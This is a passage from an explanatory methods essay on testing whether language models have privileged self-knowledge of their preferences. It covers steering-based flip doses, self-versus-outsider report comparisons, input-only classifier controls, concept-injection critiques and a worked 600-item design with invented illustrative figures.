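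*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures steerability as the slope of a line relating the dose to the average logit difference over a test set. Dividing every case's margin by this one slope would be quicker than finding each case's flip dose, but it would only rescale the margins.

The flip dose can also become roughly another estimate of the margin in a middle layer if the experimenter builds the vector by subtracting the average activation in low-margin trials from the average in high-margin trials. The vector then points in the direction in which the margin grows, so a high-margin case tends to lie far along it and needs a large push back. The vector used earlier to steer verbal confidence was built similarly, from high- and low-confidence answers. A vector built from a probe of the model's own yes-or-no answers carries the same risk.

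### Checking whether the flip dose adds anything

A simple check is to divide each flip dose by the logit margin. In the invented example, near the output, the ratio is 1 for every pair, so the flip dose adds no information beyond the margin. In the middle layer, the ratios are 2, 0.5 and 10. With real data, small margins make these ratios unstable, so plotting the flip doses against the margins is safer. Scatter that doesn't recur when the experimenter repeats the measurement with different wording is probably noise.

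The more useful check is to compare reports on cases with the same logit margin but different flip doses, like pairs 1 and 2. If reports on cases like pair 2 are wrong more often across many such comparisons, the logit margin can't explain the difference. If the error rates are equal, the flip dose adds nothing to the test.

Even a flip dose that passes these checks depends on the logits. When the margin is exactly zero, the slightest push in the right direction changes the choice, so the flip dose is zero too. If the experimenter also takes the reference state and the report from those logits, errors can cluster at small flip doses through arithmetic alone. The procedure with separate samples is therefore still necessary.

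Steering also has to work reliably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between the training examples point in a consistent direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains that too little steering has no meaningful effect and too much degrades the model's output. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, one model had no suitable steering strength within the range where its d′ stayed stable.

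Some choices will not flip before the output breaks down. The experimenter should record their flip dose as "above the maximum" and keep them in the analysis, because dropping them would remove many of the cases farthest from the boundary.

### Choosing between the three measures

| Measure | What it can share with the report | Access needed | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection strength | A direct push on the answer or its confidence | Changing activations | Whether reports of an imposed change improve with its size |
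| Early-read probe | The item's text and its effects on the activations | Reading activations, plus independent labels | Whether errors about a natural state increase near its boundary |
| Flip dose | The logits behind the choice, especially near zero | Changing activations, with several runs per case | Whether errors depend on robustness when logit margins are equal |

Most outside researchers can use these methods only on open models. The early-read probe is the most suitable of the three for testing preferences, provided it works on characters whose labels weren't used to train it. The flip dose is most useful as a second measurement on cases with matched logit margins. The experimenter can set injection strength exactly, but a rise in detection with strength would not show that a model's reports about its own preferences follow the same pattern.

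## Ruling out other explanations and reading the results

Even with an independent boundary distance, errors may increase near the boundary because close cases are hard for everyone. Suppose two condos are almost equally good by Macbeth's trained weights. The model may misreport which one it usually picks, but a person who has studied fifty of Macbeth's choices may get it wrong too. That person's errors would also increase near the boundary, even without access to the model's states.

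Some of the difficulty comes from closeness itself, and the rest comes from properties that happen to accompany closeness in a particular set of items, such as longer descriptions or more awkward numbers. An experimenter can measure and adjust for those properties. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), for example, tests whether 12 models' self-assessments still predict correct answers after controlling for length and external difficulty ratings. But no adjustment can isolate the difficulty that comes from closeness, because closeness is what the study varies. Isolating it requires another reporter who faces the same items without access to the model's state.

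The margin-for-error principle also applies to outsiders, so finding the same increase in both reporters would be consistent with the principle but wouldn't be evidence about *self*-knowledge.

### Another model as the reporter

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison by fine-tuning models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. They fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first models' behaviour. In one comparison, the model predicting itself was right 48.5% of the time and the outside model 31.8%. In another, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%.

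Binder and colleagues take the gap as evidence of privileged access. In the conference version of *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025), they limit the claim to simple tasks and report no success on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in training. Replying to critics of their post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, they accept that models might succeed through self-simulation and say they aren't claiming the models do anything very sophisticated.

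An outside model could also do worse just because it is a different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* controls for this. The study used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities. The reported measure came from eight prompts, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with the options in both orders.

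They then correlated each model's reports with its own direct measure and with every other model's. If a model has privileged access, its reports should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities.

The researchers found no such advantage. They focused on 294 sentence pairs on which the 21 models disagreed at least slightly, and even the correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The most informative comparison involved the OLMo models, some of which differ only in their random seed. Their reports had an average correlation of 0.145 with other OLMo models' probabilities and 0.134 with their own. In four word-prediction tests with 1,000 items each, the models' own probabilities had a statistically insignificant advantage of less than 0.01.

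Five of the eight grammar prompts ask about English and only three ask what the model itself would produce, so this isn't a pure test of self-report. A model could answer correctly about English and still not match its own probabilities. The null result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models were trained to predict themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a way to reconcile the two studies. On this reading, models predict themselves better because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but they don't need explicit awareness of their own processing to do so.

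### What later comparisons found

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and most later comparisons have found little or no advantage for the model itself. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and the general capability of the model giving the explanation mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

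*Strangers to Themselves* compared 12 models across nine evaluations. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking a model about itself. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved self-prediction but also changed that behaviour. An experimenter who trains a model to report on itself should therefore measure the reference state after that training.

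*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. But the researchers took the other explanations only from models outside the first model's family, so the advantage could come from similarity, a possibility that the OLMo comparison was able to exclude.

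A comparison can also miss a real advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's activations, and others used a different model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the probes using the different model's activations usually did as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so information about whether one model will answer correctly also helps predict whether the other will.

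Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success slightly better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement closed about 5% of the gap between that probe's score and a perfect score. For mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage.

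This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any information it has about its own model's success now points to the wrong answer. The gap is therefore evidence of some model-specific information, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is across all questions. Ashuach and colleagues also expect models that disagree on a question to be more uncertain about it. An experimenter who uses disagreements to compare two reporters will probably select many cases near the boundary, and should identify the disagreements from choices not used elsewhere in the analysis.

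### A predictor that sees only the input

An outside model's internal states may resemble those of the model under study. A simpler control is a classifier that sees only the input. Singh and colleagues used such classifiers to re-examine two experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of self-monitoring.

In the experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads short sentences describing everyday actions, some of them unethical. The researchers sort the sentences into two groups by how far the model's activations lie along a chosen direction. The model then sees some sentences with their group labels and has to guess the labels of new ones. Because the labels come from the model's activations, correct guesses look like reports about those activations.

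Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the token vectors before any layer of the model has processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model when the labels came from the main direction of variation in the activations.

Other labels came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgments before training this probe, so its direction was unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

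Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues study conflicting beliefs. They give the model a prompt that contradicts something it has learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. They measure how strongly each answer, Paris or Rome, appears in the activations and sort the results into three levels. The model has to predict the level from 30 labelled examples.

Here the classifiers received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", not the misleading statement. On a balanced test set, where guessing would score 33%, they were right 49% to 53% of the time. The two language models were right 39% to 47% of the time.

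The original researchers could reply in several ways. The classifiers' success shows that the input contains enough information to predict the labels, but not that the models used it that way. In the experiment on beliefs, the classifiers also learned from 450 examples, while the models were given 30. And the direction from the shuffled labels may be one that the model never uses. Similarly, people can tell when they are hungry even though they can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons.

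Singh and colleagues concede that another version of these tests might require privileged access, but they claim that the published results don't, and the replies do not refute this. A claim of self-knowledge requires at least one case where the model outperforms the input-only classifier.

In a margin-for-error test, the experimenter can train such a classifier on one set of items and plot its errors on the remaining items by distance from the boundary. If its errors increase near the boundary just as the model's do, the increase doesn't depend on access to the model's states.

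### Mistaking a prompt for an injected thought

Singh and colleagues also re-examined concept injection. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual only in injected trials, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model detected an injection or just that it noticed something odd. Singh and colleagues added trials without injection, in which they used the prompt to push the concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the concept.

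When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in none of the ordinary control trials and 10.9% of the injected trials. In trials with only the prompt and no injection, it reported one 48.5% of the time, more than four times the rate in injected trials.

In another version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers under one wording of the question:

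| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama's answers did differ slightly in the expected direction. When it reported either kind of interference, it called the interference an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a prompt. But the rates varied greatly between concepts, so this difference may not mean much. Weak injections probably don't explain the poor performance, because the researchers searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best.

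Lindsey could reply that noticing a state and knowing its source are different abilities. A person can notice sudden anxiety without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that a genuine monitor might not identify the source of what it detects. They also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic has access to the models' activations. Their results therefore don't refute his, but a correct "yes" in a design with only injected and normal trials is weaker evidence than it seemed.

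An experiment that injects a preference at several strengths should also include prompts that push the model toward the same preference without an injection. If the model's reports change in the same way in both cases, they may depend on how strong or unusual the preference is, whatever its source.

### A complete design with 600 items

The following design combines these controls with an independent distance. The choice rates and results are invented for illustration.

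1. **Items and distance.** The experimenter trains a model on the preferences of 100 characters like Macbeth and writes six new pairs of options for each. The target weights give every pair a boundary distance. The 600 pairs go into 12 bins of 50, from closest to farthest.
2. **Reference state.** The model chooses between the options of each pair in 201 separate conversations at temperature 1, with the order alternating. The option it picks more often is the reference state.
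3. **Null curve.** The model makes another 200 choices per pair, with different wording. The share of these that match the reference state is the accuracy to expect if the model "reports" by simply choosing again.
4. **Self-report.** In a new conversation at the same temperature, the model says once which option it would pick more often.
5. **Another model's report.** A twin, trained from the same base model on the same data but with a different random seed, says which option the first model would pick more often.

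The original base model, before any training, should also answer the report question. A score well above 50% would mean that some of the answers can be guessed from common sense.

With 50 reports per bin, the standard error at 50% accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such bins has a standard error of 10 points, so the experimenter would usually miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points. A single curve fitted to all 600 pairs is more sensitive. Pairs from the same character may share errors, so the experimenter should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole characters.

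Suppose the model picks its preferred option 54% of the time in the closest bin, 64% in the third, 78% in the sixth and 95% in the farthest. The results might look like this:

| Bin | Null curve | Exact self-knowledge | Self-reports | Twin's reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest) | 53% | 87% | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 64% | 100% | 80% | 66% |
| 6 | 78% | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| 12 (farthest) | 95% | 100% | 98% | 96% |

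A model with exact self-knowledge would score only 87% in the closest bin, because when its true rate of choosing the more likely option is 54%, the less likely option will be the majority of 201 choices for about 13% of pairs. But the self-reports in that bin score 31 points lower, so noise in the reference state can't explain most of their errors.

In the third bin, the self-reports are 16 points above the null curve, a little more than two standard errors. They are 14 points above the twin's reports, but that difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so this bin alone doesn't establish it. If the difference is similar in bins 3 to 6, pooling their 200 pairs reduces the standard error to about 4 points, before allowing for shared errors within characters. The experimenter should choose in advance which bins to pool.

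If the pattern held up, the model's reports would contain information that neither another choice nor the twin provides, and that information would nearly disappear at the boundary. One would expect this if very similar states tend to produce the same report.

### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports match the null curve | The errors near the boundary are no more than choosing again would produce, so they are not evidence about self-knowledge | Another question might draw out knowledge that this one didn't |
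| Self-reports exceed the null curve and the twin's reports, except near the boundary | The model has information about its own preferences, and its reports are too coarse for close cases | The model might simulate its choice instead of monitoring a state |
| Self-reports and the twin's reports follow the same curve | Close items are equally hard for a similar outsider, so the increase in errors is not specific to self-report | The twin might answer from its own, very similar preferences |
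| Self-reports are equally accurate at all distances, and well above 50% | Any margin for error is too narrow for these bins to detect | Errors might increase within the closest bin |
| Self-reports are near 50% at all distances | The reports contain little or no information about the preference, so the prediction has no test | The model might have misunderstood the question |

These outcomes can overlap. For example, if both reporters exceed the null curve by the same amount, the reports contain real information about the model's preferences, but there is no evidence that getting it requires privileged access. The most useful pairs are then those on which the model and its twin usually choose differently, because a twin that answers from its own preferences will be wrong about the first model there.

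The null curve is also a check on the distance measure. It should rise from near 50% in the closest bin to a much higher value in the farthest. If it is flat, the target weights don't predict how consistently the model chooses, and a flat error rate in the self-reports is not evidence for or against the margin-for-error prediction.

### Questions for a published claim

A reviewer who reads that a model's self-reports fail near a boundary, as the margin-for-error principle suggests, can ask:

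- What is the state, and could the model be in it without giving the matching report?
- Which outputs supplied the distance, the reference state and the report, and did the researchers use any output twice?
- What pattern of errors would the same design produce if the model reported by choosing again?
- Is the boundary the model's own, and do its choices approach an even split there?
- How many cases are in the closest group, and how often would the reference state be wrong for them?
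- Did the researchers drop unusable answers, and were these more common near the boundary?
- Does a closely related model make the same errors when it reports on the same cases?
- How well does a classifier do if it sees only the input?
- Did the researchers choose the groups, the cutoffs and the result that would count against them before they saw the data?
- Is the conclusion about how often reports are wrong or about what the model knows? If it is about knowledge, what argument connects the two?
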